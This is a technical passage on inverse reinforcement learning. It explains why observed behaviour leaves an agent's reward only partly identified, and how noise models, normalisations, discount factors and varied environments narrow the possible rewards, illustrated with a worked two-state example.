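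An assumption about the reward helps only if it is true, and the observed actions may not show that it is false. If the true reward has c = 0, it isn't a state-only reward, because leaving state 2 earns less than staying there. An observer who assumed a state-only reward would still find one that fits the behaviour perfectly. Under any such reward, the two possible mistakes lose the same amount of reward, as they do at c = −1. The observer would conclude that always staying and always switching are equally good, although always staying actually earns 1 more.

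### How algorithms choose one reward

Most algorithms return a single reward even when many are compatible with the observed behavior. To compare how they choose, suppose the observer knows the other three rewards in the two-state example, knows that c lies between −1 and 1, and sees the agent switch in state 1. Then c could be any value from −1 up to 0.5.

*Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) gives one version of Ng and Russell's rule for separating the observed policy from the alternatives. This version sums, over all states, the gap in Q-value between the observed action and the next best action, then subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. The weight λ controls how strongly the rule favors rewards close to zero.

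Without the penalty, the rule makes the gap as large as possible. The gap is 0.5 − c in state 1 and 1.5 in state 2, so the rule returns c = −1, the lowest value the analyst allowed. With a limit of −10, it would return −10, and without a limit there would be no largest gap.

With the penalty, the part of the objective that depends on c is −c − λ|c|. If c moves one unit below zero, the gap grows by 1 and the penalty by λ. The rule returns −1 if λ is below 1 and 0 if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, all values from −1 to 0 tie. No weight λ makes the rule return 0.3, even if 0.3 is the true value of c.

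*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) describes a related method that sets a target margin of at least 1 between the observed action and every alternative, adds a penalty of C for each unit of shortfall, and also penalises the squares of the reward weights. With c as the only unknown weight, the method minimises ½c² + C · max(0, c + 0.5). If C is at least 0.5, the answer is c = −0.5, the value closest to zero that achieves the full margin. If C is smaller, the answer is c = −C.

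A Bayesian observer starts with a probability distribution over rewards and updates it. If the observer initially considers every value of c between −1 and 1 equally likely and then sees the agent switch, it rules out the values above 0.5 and still considers the rest equally likely. The posterior mean is the midpoint of −1 and 0.5, or −0.25.

| Rule | Value of c | Always staying minus always switching |
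|---|---|---|
| Largest margin | −1 | 0 |
| Margin with absolute-value penalty, λ below 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Margin with absolute-value penalty, λ above 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit margin with squared penalty, C at least 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Posterior mean from a uniform prior | −0.25 | 0.75 |

All five answers fit the same behaviour equally well. They also depend on the range the observer allowed for c. If c could have been anywhere from −3 to 1, the posterior mean would have been −1.25, and always switching would have looked better than always staying.

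These calculations make the problem easier than it usually is, because they treat three of the four rewards as known. If all four are unknown and lie between −1 and 1, the two margins add up to

2R(2, stay) − R(1, stay) − R(2, switch)

The reward for switching in state 1 cancels out of the total margin, because raising it makes switching more attractive in state 1 but also gives an agent in state 2 a better reason to leave. The largest total margin is therefore 4 whatever this reward is. Each value of the reward orders the policies in the same way as some c between −1 and 0, so the order that results depends on how the program solving the problem breaks the tie.

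A small penalty breaks this tie by setting the reward for switching in state 1 to zero. For λ below 1, the other rewards keep their extreme values, and the policies rank as they do when c = −0.4. For λ between 1 and 2, only staying in state 2 has a non-zero reward, which gives the original example with c = 0. Above 2, the penalty outweighs the margins and the rule sets every reward to zero. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, explains that a stronger penalty produces a simpler reward with fewer non-zero entries. It can be reasonable to expect a simple reward, but observing the optimal actions provides no evidence that the reward is simple.

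When all the rewards are unknown, the prior in the Bayesian version can also favour some policies before any behaviour is observed. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that even a uniform distribution over rewards between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others. In the two-state example, integrating over the four rewards gives always staying a probability of 5/36, or about 14%, of being optimal, while each of the other three deterministic policies has a probability of 31/108, or about 29%.

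Lazzati and Metelli use a prior that bounds the optimal values and advantages instead of the rewards, and show that this makes all deterministic policies equally likely. They then average the compatible rewards. Planning with this average is equivalent to minimising the average loss of return over all the compatible rewards, because returns are linear in the rewards.

If the expert visits every state, we can work out this mean from the recipe for compatible rewards. The state values range equally far above and below zero, so they average to zero. The losses all range from zero to the same limit, so they have the same average. After rescaling, the mean reward is 1 for each action the expert takes and 0 for every other action. This is the uninformative reward from the start of the subject, now with a statistical justification. In the two-state example, it makes both mistakes equally bad, so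 it ranks policies in the same order as c = −1. When Lazzati and Metelli tried it in a grid world where the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction, the resulting policy largely repeated the expert's earlier actions.

A good selection rule can still reduce the worst-case error. In the first comparison, the posterior mean of −0.25 is wrong about c by at most 0.75, while an estimate of −1 can be wrong by 1.5. No estimate can guarantee an error below 0.75, which is half the width of the interval. Skalse and Abate prove the same limit for general distances between rewards, where any selection rule has a worst-case error of at least half the largest distance between two compatible rewards.

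### Returning the whole feasible set

An algorithm can also return every compatible reward instead of choosing one. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) traces this collection, called the feasible set, to work by Metelli and colleagues in 2021 and 2023. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines the set by requiring that no action have a positive advantage over the expert's policy, which is the same condition as Ng and Russell's inequalities. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the recipe for compatible rewards that applies to tasks of fixed length.

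The statistical problem is then to estimate a set, and the error is the distance between the set computed from data and the true one. Errors about the environment shift the boundaries of the estimated set. In the two-state example, suppose the learner wrongly believes that switching out of state 1 succeeds only 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in state 1 with no reward. The learner would value switching at 0.89 instead of 1 and put the upper limit on c at 0.44 instead of 0.5.

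Missing observations can do more harm. The original definition requires the expert's action in every state, including states that the expert never visits. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) shows that if a learner keeps only the rewards that fit every action the expert might have taken in an unseen state, all actions there have to be optimal, which leaves only rewards with a trivial form. If the recordings in the two-state example never include state 1, and the other three rewards are known, the only value of c that fits both possible actions there is 0.5. The learner would choose this value because it makes the missing observation irrelevant. *Reward Compatibility* therefore uses a definition that does not need the expert's policy in every state.

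*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that the feasible set can shrink when the learner also watches agents that are not optimal. In the two-state example, suppose a second agent always stays, and the learner knows that its return is at most 1 below the best possible. Its actual shortfall is 0.5 − c, so c must be at least −0.5. Watching the optimal agent could not give this lower limit, because that agent never makes the mistake whose penalty depends on c. A second agent that always switches would not help, because it falls short by 1.5 whatever c is.

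Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend this idea to groups in which nobody is optimal. The observer supplies an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. Each limit gives a set of possible rewards, and the method keeps the rewards that lie in all the sets. It also requires the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. This excludes the all-zero reward but still allows a constant reward, so the method then picks the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage in return over a baseline policy. The result can depend on the baseline. In the two-state example with c between −1 and 0.5, comparing the optimal agent with one that always stays selects c = −1, while comparing it with one that always switches leaves every value of c tied.

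Kim and colleagues tested the method in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. It barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, for a method that fitted a single probabilistic model of behaviour to the pooled recordings. So demonstrators with different gaps in their knowledge can together reveal a good policy that none of them follows.

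The test does not check whether the learned reward ranks the other policies correctly. A constant reward would get a perfect score of zero because it makes every policy optimal. The method also relies on limits the observer supplies, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance. In the two-state example, tightening the limit on the agent that always stays from 1 to 0.5 would raise the lowest possible c from −0.5 to 0, without any new observation of either agent.

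## Why noisy behaviour can reveal more than optimal behaviour

An optimal agent never makes mistakes, so it never shows what they would cost. An agent that sometimes errs can show this, provided it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The Boltzmann-rational policy is a common model of such an agent. It takes each action with probability

π(a | s) = exp(β A⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β A⋆(s, b)), summing over all actions b

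The positive parameter β sets how strongly the agent responds to losses. The agent chooses almost at random when β is close to zero and almost always acts optimally when β is very large. An optimal action has an advantage of zero, so its weight in the sum is 1, and every suboptimal action has a smaller weight.

In the two-state example with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, staying in state 1 loses 0.5 if c = 0. The weight on staying is exp(−0.5), or 0.607, so the agent stays with probability 0.607 / 1.607 = 0.378. If c = −2, the loss is 2.5 and the probability drops to 0.076. The two rewards have the same optimal actions, but an observer can tell them apart by counting how often the agent stays.

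The log-odds of an action are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. For any c below γ, the log-odds of switching in state 1 are β(γ − c). In state 2, the log-odds of staying are β(1 + γ), whatever c is. If the observer knows the other three rewards but not β, they can calculate β from the log-odds in state 2, then c from the log-odds in state 1. For example, if γ = 0.5 and the agent stays in state 2 with probability 0.953 and switches in state 1 with probability 0.731, the log-odds are 3 and 1, so β = 2 and c = 0.

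### What the two standard models of noise reveal

The same calculation works in any finite environment. Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann formula gives β A⋆(s, a) minus a term that is the same for every action in the state. The most frequent action is optimal and has an advantage of zero, so subtracting its log-probability removes that term:

A⋆(s, a) = (1/β) · [ log π(a | s) − the largest log π(b | s) over all actions b ]

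The policy and the advantages therefore determine each other. As noted earlier, two rewards have the same advantages exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and successor redistribution. This proves Skalse and Abate's theorem that, for a given β, two rewards have the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ only in these two ways.

Since both changes preserve the policy order, an observer can recover that order from a Boltzmann-rational policy, even without knowing β. The observer still learns the advantages up to a positive multiple, which is enough to determine the order. Noisy behaviour therefore narrows the cone of rewards compatible with optimal behaviour to a ray within it.

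The other standard model is the maximum causal entropy policy. It maximises the expected discounted return plus, at each step, a weight α times the entropy of the agent's choice, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). Entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely, so the agent gives up some reward to stay unpredictable. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational agent, which evaluates each action as if it would act optimally afterwards, a maximum causal entropy agent allows for its own later randomness. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a choice between a direct train and a route with several connections that is slightly faster if nothing goes wrong. A traveller who expects to make mistakes may prefer the direct train.

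Let V(s) be the best value of this combined objective from state s. The maximum causal entropy policy then satisfies

α log π(a | s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ τ(s' | s, a) V(s') − V(s), summing over s'

The right-hand side is the reward after shaping with the potential V. Two rewards with the same policy have the same left-hand side, so they again differ only by shaping and redistribution. Conversely, shaping with any potential Φ lowers V(s) and the value of every action in s by Φ(s), which leaves the policy unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove the same result for this model, so behaviour under this model also reveals the policy order.

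With α = 1, the maximum causal entropy agent stays in state 1 with probability 0.414 if c = 0 and 0.072 if c = −2. It leaves state 2 with probability 0.206 if c = 0 and 0.174 if c = −2, because a later mistake in state 1 reduces its reward more when c = −2. The Boltzmann-rational agent does not account for this risk and leaves state 2 with probability 0.182 in both cases.

The formula also implies that α log π is itself compatible with the behaviour, so the observer can use it as a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that any reward compatible with this model gives the same differences in value between policies. In the example with c = 0 and α = 1, always staying has a return of −1.11 when log π is the reward, and always switching has a return of −2.11. Always staying is better by 1, as it is under the true reward.

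### How much noise is useful

These theorems assume that the observer knows the exact probability of every action. In practice, the observer has to estimate it, and this becomes difficult when mistakes are very rare. The last two columns below show how many visits to state 1 it takes to estimate c with a standard error of 0.1, if the agent is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows β and the other rewards:

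| β | Probability of staying, c = 0 | Probability of staying, c = −2 | Visits needed, c = 0 | Visits needed, c = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.488 | 0.438 | 40,000 | 41,000 |
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.076 | 426 | 1,426 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.000004 | 57 | 1.1 million |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.00000000001 | 150 | 72 billion |

At β = 0.1, the agent barely responds to the reward. At β = 10, it makes so few mistakes that the observer has few to count, especially if c = −2. As β grows without limit, both probabilities approach zero and the observer sees only optimal actions. The most informative amount of noise depends on the size of the loss, so no single β is best for every action.

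Noise helps only if it depends on the reward. Suppose an agent picks a wrong action 20% of the time, regardless of how much reward the mistake loses. It stays in state 1 with probability 0.2 both for c = 0 and for c = −2. Anyone who knows the optimal actions and the error rate can compute this agent's whole policy, so watching it reveals no more about the reward than watching an optimal agent.

An observer who doesn't know the formula for the error rate can still learn something about c if they know that the agent makes mistakes with larger losses less often and follows the same rule in both states. Suppose the agent stays in state 1 with probability 0.378 and leaves state 2 with probability 0.182. Staying in state 1 is the more frequent mistake, so its loss, 0.5 − c, must be smaller than the 1.5 lost by leaving state 2. So c is above −1, and always staying is better than always switching.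 The observer still can't determine c itself.

Skalse and colleagues find a similar pattern when people judge which of two recorded runs is better. A judge who never errs reveals only which run has the higher return. If the judge's errors follow a Boltzmann distribution, the error rate also reveals how far apart the returns are, so noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward function than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the precise form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times, and that many other kinds of noise don't reveal the size of the difference.

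Skalse and Abate prove that a policy model that changes continuously with the reward must depend on the reward's scale, unless it gives the same policy for every reward. Suppose multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the policy. As the multiplier shrinks toward zero, the reward approaches zero everywhere while the policy stays the same. By continuity, that policy must be the one the model gives when all rewards are zero. This holds for any starting reward, so the model gives the same policy for every reward.

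The agent with a fixed error rate ignores scale, but it isn't a counterexample, because its behaviour jumps when the optimal action changes. At c = 0.499 it stays in state 1 with probability 0.2, and at c = 0.501 with probability 0.8. The Boltzmann-rational agent stays with probability close to 0.5 on both sides of the boundary, because its chance of choosing the worse action depends on how much it would lose by doing so. This dependence is also why its behaviour reveals the size of the losses.

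### The same problem in economics

Economists use the same mathematics in dynamic discrete choice models, but they explain the noise differently. In these models, each available action gives the agent R(s, a) plus a random shock, which the agent sees before choosing but the observer doesn't. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values, the observed choices follow exactly the maximum causal entropy formula, with the scale of the shocks in place of α. An apparent mistake is then an optimal response to a shock the observer can't see. For example, a bus company may keep a worn engine for another month because its workshop is busy.

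John Rust's 1987 model of engine replacement is the classic case. It fixes the reward of one action at zero to select one reward from all those that fit the choices, which economists call a normalisation. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that, to identify such a model, the analyst has to fix the distribution of the shocks, the discount factor and the payoffs of one reference action. The choices then determine the remaining payoffs.

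*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this step. The analyst chooses a weighted average of the rewards in each state and fixes its value, and the paper proves that exactly one reward then fits the behaviour. The method first estimates the policy and then finds the reward by solving a linear equation. In medicine, for example, the analyst could set the reward of standard care from historical outcome data.

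Applied to the maximum causal entropy agent with c = 0, three different normalisations give three different rewards:

| Normalisation | 1, stay | 1, switch | 2, stay | 2, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching earns 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Staying earns 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| The two actions in each state average 0 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 | −0.625 |

The first row is the original reward, because switching earns 0 in the example. The second is the shaped reward from the earlier potential-shaping example. All three rows rank policies the same way, so the choice between them makes no difference in this environment. The choice can matter if the transition probabilities or discount factor change, and the behaviour observed here can't show which row is right.

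Other researchers choose a reward by assuming it is simple. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study tasks with a fixed deadline and a reward that may change at every step. Such a reward is even more ambiguous than a constant one, because the observer can choose a different potential for each step. They look for a compatible reward that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm starts at the deadline and extends a constant reward backwards until it no longer fits, then starts a new interval. They prove that the algorithm minimises the number of changes and runs in polynomial time.

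The result need not be unique, since adding the same number to every reward alters neither the policy nor the number of changes. But the assumption can remove most of the ambiguity. If the reward in the two-state example is constant and the deadline is at least two steps away, the behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant. Any other shaping would change the reward at the last step by a different amount from the earlier rewards, because there are no later steps to compensate for it. Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards that combine a small number of unknown features. Finding the smallest number of features is a hard optimisation problem, so they use convex approximations.

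### When the error model is wrong

The extra information in noisy behaviour comes from an assumption about how the agent errs, and an observer may not be able to check that assumption from the behaviour. Suppose c = 0 and the agent is Boltzmann-rational, but more careful in state 1 (β = 4) than in state 2 (β = 1). Its log-odds of switching in state 1 are 4 × 0.5 = 2. An observer who assumes β = 1 in both states solves 0.5 − c = 2 and infers c = −1.5.

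Under this estimate, always staying returns 1 + c = −0.5 and always switching returns 0. Always staying actually returns 1, so the observer wrongly ranks always switching above it. The observer can't detect this error from the data, because an agent with β = 1 and c = −1.5 would behave identically in both states.

More data doesn't help either. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses a maximum causal entropy method for rewards built from known features. It proves that, with n recorded runs, the squared error in the feature weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, ignoring combinations of weights that don't affect behaviour. This rate also applies when the model is wrong, but the estimate then converges to the best-fitting reward in the chosen family, which may not be the agent's own. With more runs, the observer in the example would become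 increasingly certain that c = −1.5.

If the observer allows β to be any positive number in each state, any c below 0.5 fits the behaviour. The observer then learns no more about the policy order from the noisy behaviour than from the optimal actions alone. With three or more actions in a state, the observer can still learn the ratios between the losses in that state, but can't compare losses in different states.

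The observer can still learn something useful from a weaker assumption, that neither β is more than twice the other. Suppose the log-odds are 0.5 in state 1 and 1.5 in state 2. The loss from staying in state 1 is then between 0.25 and 1, which puts c between −0.5 and 0.25. Always staying is better than always switching for every value of c in this range. This conclusion fails only if the agent could be at least three times as sensitive to losses in state 2 as in state 1.

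Skalse and Abate work out in general which errors in the model are harmless. They call a model robust to a particular kind of agent if every reward the observer could infer from that agent's behaviour is equivalent to the true one. What counts as equivalent can be the optimal policies or the whole policy order:

| Model the observer assumes | Other agents for which the inferred optimal policies are right | Other agents for which the inferred policy order is right |
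|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any agent that sometimes takes every action and takes the optimal ones most often | Boltzmann-rational agents with a different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Maximum causal entropy agents with a different α |

Under the optimality model, every pattern of optimal actions corresponds to exactly one set of optimal policies, so the observer infers the wrong set if an agent's behaviour ever produces a different pattern. The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error if the observer only wants the optimal policies. It gives the right ones for the agent with β = 4 in one state and 1 in the other, and for the agent that errs 20% of the time, because both usually act optimally.

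The policy order is more sensitive to errors about how the agent behaves. A wrong β is harmless if it is the same in every state, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling the reward, which leaves the order unchanged. Any other error changes the order for some rewards, though the effect of a particular error may be small. For example, suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent has β = 1 and c = 0, and an observer mistakes it for a maximum causal entropy agent with α = 1. The observer would infer a reward that ranks policies as c = −0.083 does. This is close to the true value, and it ranks always staying above always switching.

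Small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. They prove that no continuous model can guarantee a difference below 1, however small the error in the policy. The problem arises for rewards close to zero. An agent that is almost indifferent behaves much like one choosing at random, and so does an agent with the opposite preferences, so a slight error in the estimated probabilities can make one look like the other. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such rewards may be rare and that an observer could rule them out by assuming a minimum reward size.

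The observer's description of the environment can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that any model unaffected by successor redistribution is not robust to errors in the transition probabilities. They also prove that any model unaffected by shaping is not robust to errors in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions never influence the next state. Both results apply to all three standard models and to arbitrarily small errors. If the observer assumes a discount of γ' instead of γ, the inferred reward may contain the shaping terms γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s). At the true discount, these terms no longer cancel and leave a bonus of (γ' − γ)Φ(s') for arriving in s', which can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be.

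Outside knowledge can limit this damage. If the observer knows β and the other three rewards in the two-state example, assuming γ = 0.6 instead of 0.5 moves the estimate of c only from 0 to 0.1. The log-odds in state 2 would be 1.5 instead of the expected 1.6, which would alert the observer to the mistake.

### When the way the agent plans is unknown

An observer can't reliably avoid these errors by learning the reward and the agent's planner together from behaviour alone. A planner is a rule that turns rewards into policies, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate it from the reward. For example, if an agent tends to choose what its reward R favours, another agent could have the reward −R and tend to choose what its reward disfavours. The two would behave identically in every environment.

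In the two-state example, a planner that ignores the reward could also produce the observed probabilities, and the reward could then be anything. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, because the planner that reverses preferences is hardly more complicated than the ordinary one, and a planner that ignores the reward doesn't need a complicated reward to go with it. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner that prefers joint simplicity will always face degenerate solutions of this kind.

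To separate the agent's reward from how it plans, the observer needs evidence or assumptions from elsewhere. An observer who already knows the agent's reward in some tasks can use its behaviour there to infer how it plans, but must then assume that it plans the same way when the reward is unknown. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) had significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which a wrong model of behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model reduced them.

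### Agents that change their minds over time

Most models of behaviour assume exponential discounting, with the weights γᵗ used so far. Psychologists and economists have found that hyperbolic discounting often fits people's behaviour better. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1 / (1 + kt), with k > 0. An agent that discounts this way may make a plan and later prefer to abandon it.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it earns −1, exercising earns −16, enjoying the benefits earns 30, and going home at any point earns 0 and ends the task. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so buying the membership looks worthwhile. Once the agent has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so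 going home is better.

A naive agent doesn't foresee this change, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent realises that it wouldn't exercise, so it never buys the membership. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan and exercises.

Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each agent by replacing the usual Q-function in the Boltzmann formula with one that matches how the agent plans. They consider only tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic returns can otherwise be infinite. For naive and sophisticated agents, they prove that noisy behaviour determines the reward up to an adapted form of potential shaping, which changes the values the agent computes for all actions in a state by the same amount.

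The adapted shaping preserves the agent's own behaviour, but not the optimal policies under exponential discounting. In the gym example, suppose instead that buying the membership earns 1, exercising earns −1, and the benefits earn 0. A naive agent again values buying at 1 and exercising at −1. Under either reward, with β = 1, it buys the membership with probability 0.731 and then exercises with probability 0.269.

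Suppose someone uses the inferred reward to plan for this person, with exponential discounting and γ = 0.9. Under the first reward, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, so the best plan is to buy the membership and use it. Under the second reward, the best plan is to buy the membership and go home. The observed choices fit both rewards equally well, so they can't show whether the person wants to be fit but keeps putting off the effort, or enjoys signing up but dislikes exercise.

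Skalse and Abate prove that the problem in the gym example arises for every reward in almost any task that always ends, unless the agent's weight on a reward one step away equals γ. Their proof excludes only tasks in which the agent's actions never affect which state comes next.

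## What further environments and discount rates add

If an agent's reward stays fixed while the discount factor or the transition probabilities change, its new behaviour can rule out rewards that fitted its old behaviour.

In the two-state example, suppose the observer knows that c lies between 0 and 1 and knows the other three rewards. As before, staying in state 1 loses γ − c, so the agent switches there exactly when c is below γ. Each discount factor therefore tests whether c is above or below that number. If c = 0.3, three tests give the following results:

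| Discount factor | Action in state 1 | Range left for c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Switch | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | Switch | 0.25 to 0.375 |

Testing the midpoint of the remaining range halves it each time, so n tests locate c to within 2⁻ⁿ, and ten tests leave a range narrower than 0.001. This method requires choosing each discount factor after seeing the previous result. Three discount factors fixed in advance at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would leave a range of 0.25, twice as wide as the one in the table.

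An experimenter usually can't change how patient an agent is, but can lower its effective discount factor by giving the task a chance of ending after each step. If the task continues with probability q after each step, and the agent earns nothing once it ends, an agent with discount factor γ behaves as if the factor were qγ. If γ = 0.5, a 50% chance of ending gives an effective discount factor of 0.25, and a 25% chance gives 0.375. This method can't raise the effective discount factor above γ.

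No discount factor can separate c = 0 from c = −2, because an agent with c at or below zero switches in state 1 for every γ between 0 and 1. Changing the transitions can separate them. Suppose "stay" in state 1 instead moves the agent to state 2 and "switch" leaves it in state 1, while each action earns the same as before. With γ = 0.5, choosing "stay" is worth c + 1, and choosing "switch" forever is worth 0. The agent therefore chooses "stay" if c = 0 and "switch" if c = −2. For any γ, the agent is indifferent between the two actions when c = −γ / (1 − γ). This threshold takes every negative value as γ varies, so a similar search can locate any negative c.

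This experiment works only if the reward depends on the action and not on the successor state. Otherwise, rewiring creates new transitions, and the earlier observations contain no information about their rewards.

### Why finitely many experiments leave some ambiguity

The counting argument for one environment extends to any finite number of them. The two-state example has nine possible patterns of optimal actions, so N experiments can produce at most 9ᴺ combined results. In general, the limit is

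(2^|A| − 1)^(N|S|)

Choosing the second environment based on the first pattern doesn't raise this limit, because there are still at most nine first patterns, each followed by at most nine second patterns. If the experimenter chooses at random, the same limit holds for any given sequence of random choices. Since there are uncountably many policy orders, some combined result must fit uncountably many of them.

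A test can still reveal c exactly by luck. If c were 0.375, the third test in the table would show a tie in state 1, and the observer would know c. But a search with n tests can find at most 2ⁿ − 1 values of c this way.

If the true reward produces no ties in any of the N environments, a small enough change to the rewards leaves all the observed patterns unchanged, as in a single environment. The compatible set therefore includes every reward close enough to the true one, and more experiments can shrink the set but not reduce it to a single policy order.

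This argument fails if there are infinitely many experiments. An endless search would determine any c between 0 and 1 exactly. Observing the agent's optimal actions at every discount factor between 0 and 1 would also determine c, because the action in state 1 changes at γ = c. There are still only finitely many patterns of actions, but the discount factor at which the pattern changes can be any real number between 0 and 1.

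### How often the optimal policy can change

Feinberg and He (2026), in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, restate a well-known result for finite environments with rewards R(s, a). The range of discount factors divides into finitely many intervals, and the set of optimal policies stays the same within each one. An observer who sees the optimal policies for every discount factor therefore gets a finite list of these sets and a finite list of the discount factors where the set changes. At each of these discount factors, an action becomes or stops being optimal, which gives a linear equation that the rewards must satisfy.

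*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives an explicit bound. For a fixed reward, there are at most

(2|S| + 1) · Σ |F(s)| (|F(s)| − 1) / 2, summing over s

different sets of optimal policies as γ varies between 0 and 1. F(s) is the set of distinct ways in which deterministic policies distribute their discounted visits over states, starting from s. The bound assumes that the reward depends only on the state, so that these visits determine the return.

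A similar argument works for rewards R(s, a). The value of a deterministic policy from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, with degree at most |S| − 1 in the numerator and |S| in the denominator. The difference between two such values has a numerator of degree at most 2|S| − 1. Two policies therefore have equal value from a given state either at every discount factor or at no more than 2|S| − 1 of them.

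The published bound can be very loose. From either state in the two-state environment, an agent can remain, move once and remain, or alternate forever, so the bound is 5 × (3 + 3) = 30. But with a state-only reward, the optimal policies never change with γ, because both states are always one step away and the agent goes to the better one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that changes can occur in a deterministic environment if and only if the agent can face a choice between a smaller immediate reward and a larger delayed one. The example's action-dependent rewards create such a choice, between earning c now and earning 1 from the next step onwards.

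Even a complete sweep of discount factors may provide too few equations to identify the reward. With c = 0.3, behaviour in the example changes only once. If the reward for leaving state 2 is also unknown, the observer can't tell whether it is 0 or −5, because the agent stays in state 2 at every discount factor in both cases.

### Letting the experimenter choose the environment

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an experimenter who can change the transitions freely. The states and the agent's reward stay fixed, and the reward depends only on the state. In each round, the experimenter chooses an environment and sees one optimal policy for it.

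Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Scaling a state-only reward by a positive number or adding a constant never changes the optimal policies in any environment, so no experiment can detect it. They prove that any other difference between two rewards changes the optimal policies in some environment. They therefore rescale every non-constant reward so that the worst state earns 0 and the best earns 1, and try to find the values in between.

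The method first finds the best and worst states through a knockout tournament. For each pair of states, the environment lets the agent stay where it is or move to the other state, and the agent's choice shows which state has the higher reward. One environment can divide all the states into pairs and test them together, so each round eliminates about half the candidates.

In each remaining state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability p and to the best state otherwise. If the state earns x on the rescaled range, the agent prefers the gamble when 1 − p is greater than x. Changing p gives a binary search for x, and one environment can run this search for all the states at once.

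This resolves the earlier three-state example, in which the states earned 0, x and 1 and the agent's behaviour gave no information about x. If the agent in the middle state prefers a gamble with p = 0.5 to staying, x must be below 0.5. Further gambles narrow the range for x, as the discount factors did for c.

The method needs a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, it uses seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to locate the other rewards, for a total of 21. Each halving of the error requires one more environment, so the method can reach any chosen accuracy but cannot reach zero error for every reward.

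The guarantee excludes constant rewards, because an indifferent agent may happen to behave as if it cared about something, and no experiment could then show that it didn't. The guarantee also requires the reward to depend only on the state. If one of the actions carried its own penalty, the agent's choice between staying and gambling would depend on that penalty as well as on x.

Real experimenters can rarely change the transitions so freely, so Amin and Singh also study an experimenter who must choose from a given collection of environments. For each environment, their greedy method considers the possible result that would rule out the smallest volume of compatible rewards, then picks the environment for which that volume is largest. To guarantee almost the same reduction in volume as the best possible strategy, the method needs more environments by at most a logarithmic factor. Calculating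 the best next environment exactly is usually impractical, so they estimate it from samples.

Amin and Singh tested the idea in 10-by-10 mazes where the experimenter could place the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. They tried many combinations of a single maze and a rule for selecting one compatible reward function. Even the best combination had an average error above 5 on the square it misjudged most. Moving the walls helps because it changes how long the agent has to wait for each reward. For instance, an agent that normally heads for one square may choose a less rewarding one if the walls make the first much farther away.

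*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), makes generalisation to new tasks the main goal. They point out that most earlier work learned from a fixed environment, and that methods using several environments still aimed to imitate behaviour in those environments. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a machine act together, and the human can help resolve the machine's uncertainty. Amin et al. note that this work considered only one environment, so the reward remained unidentifiable.

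### Why two conditions can be enough for a noisy agent

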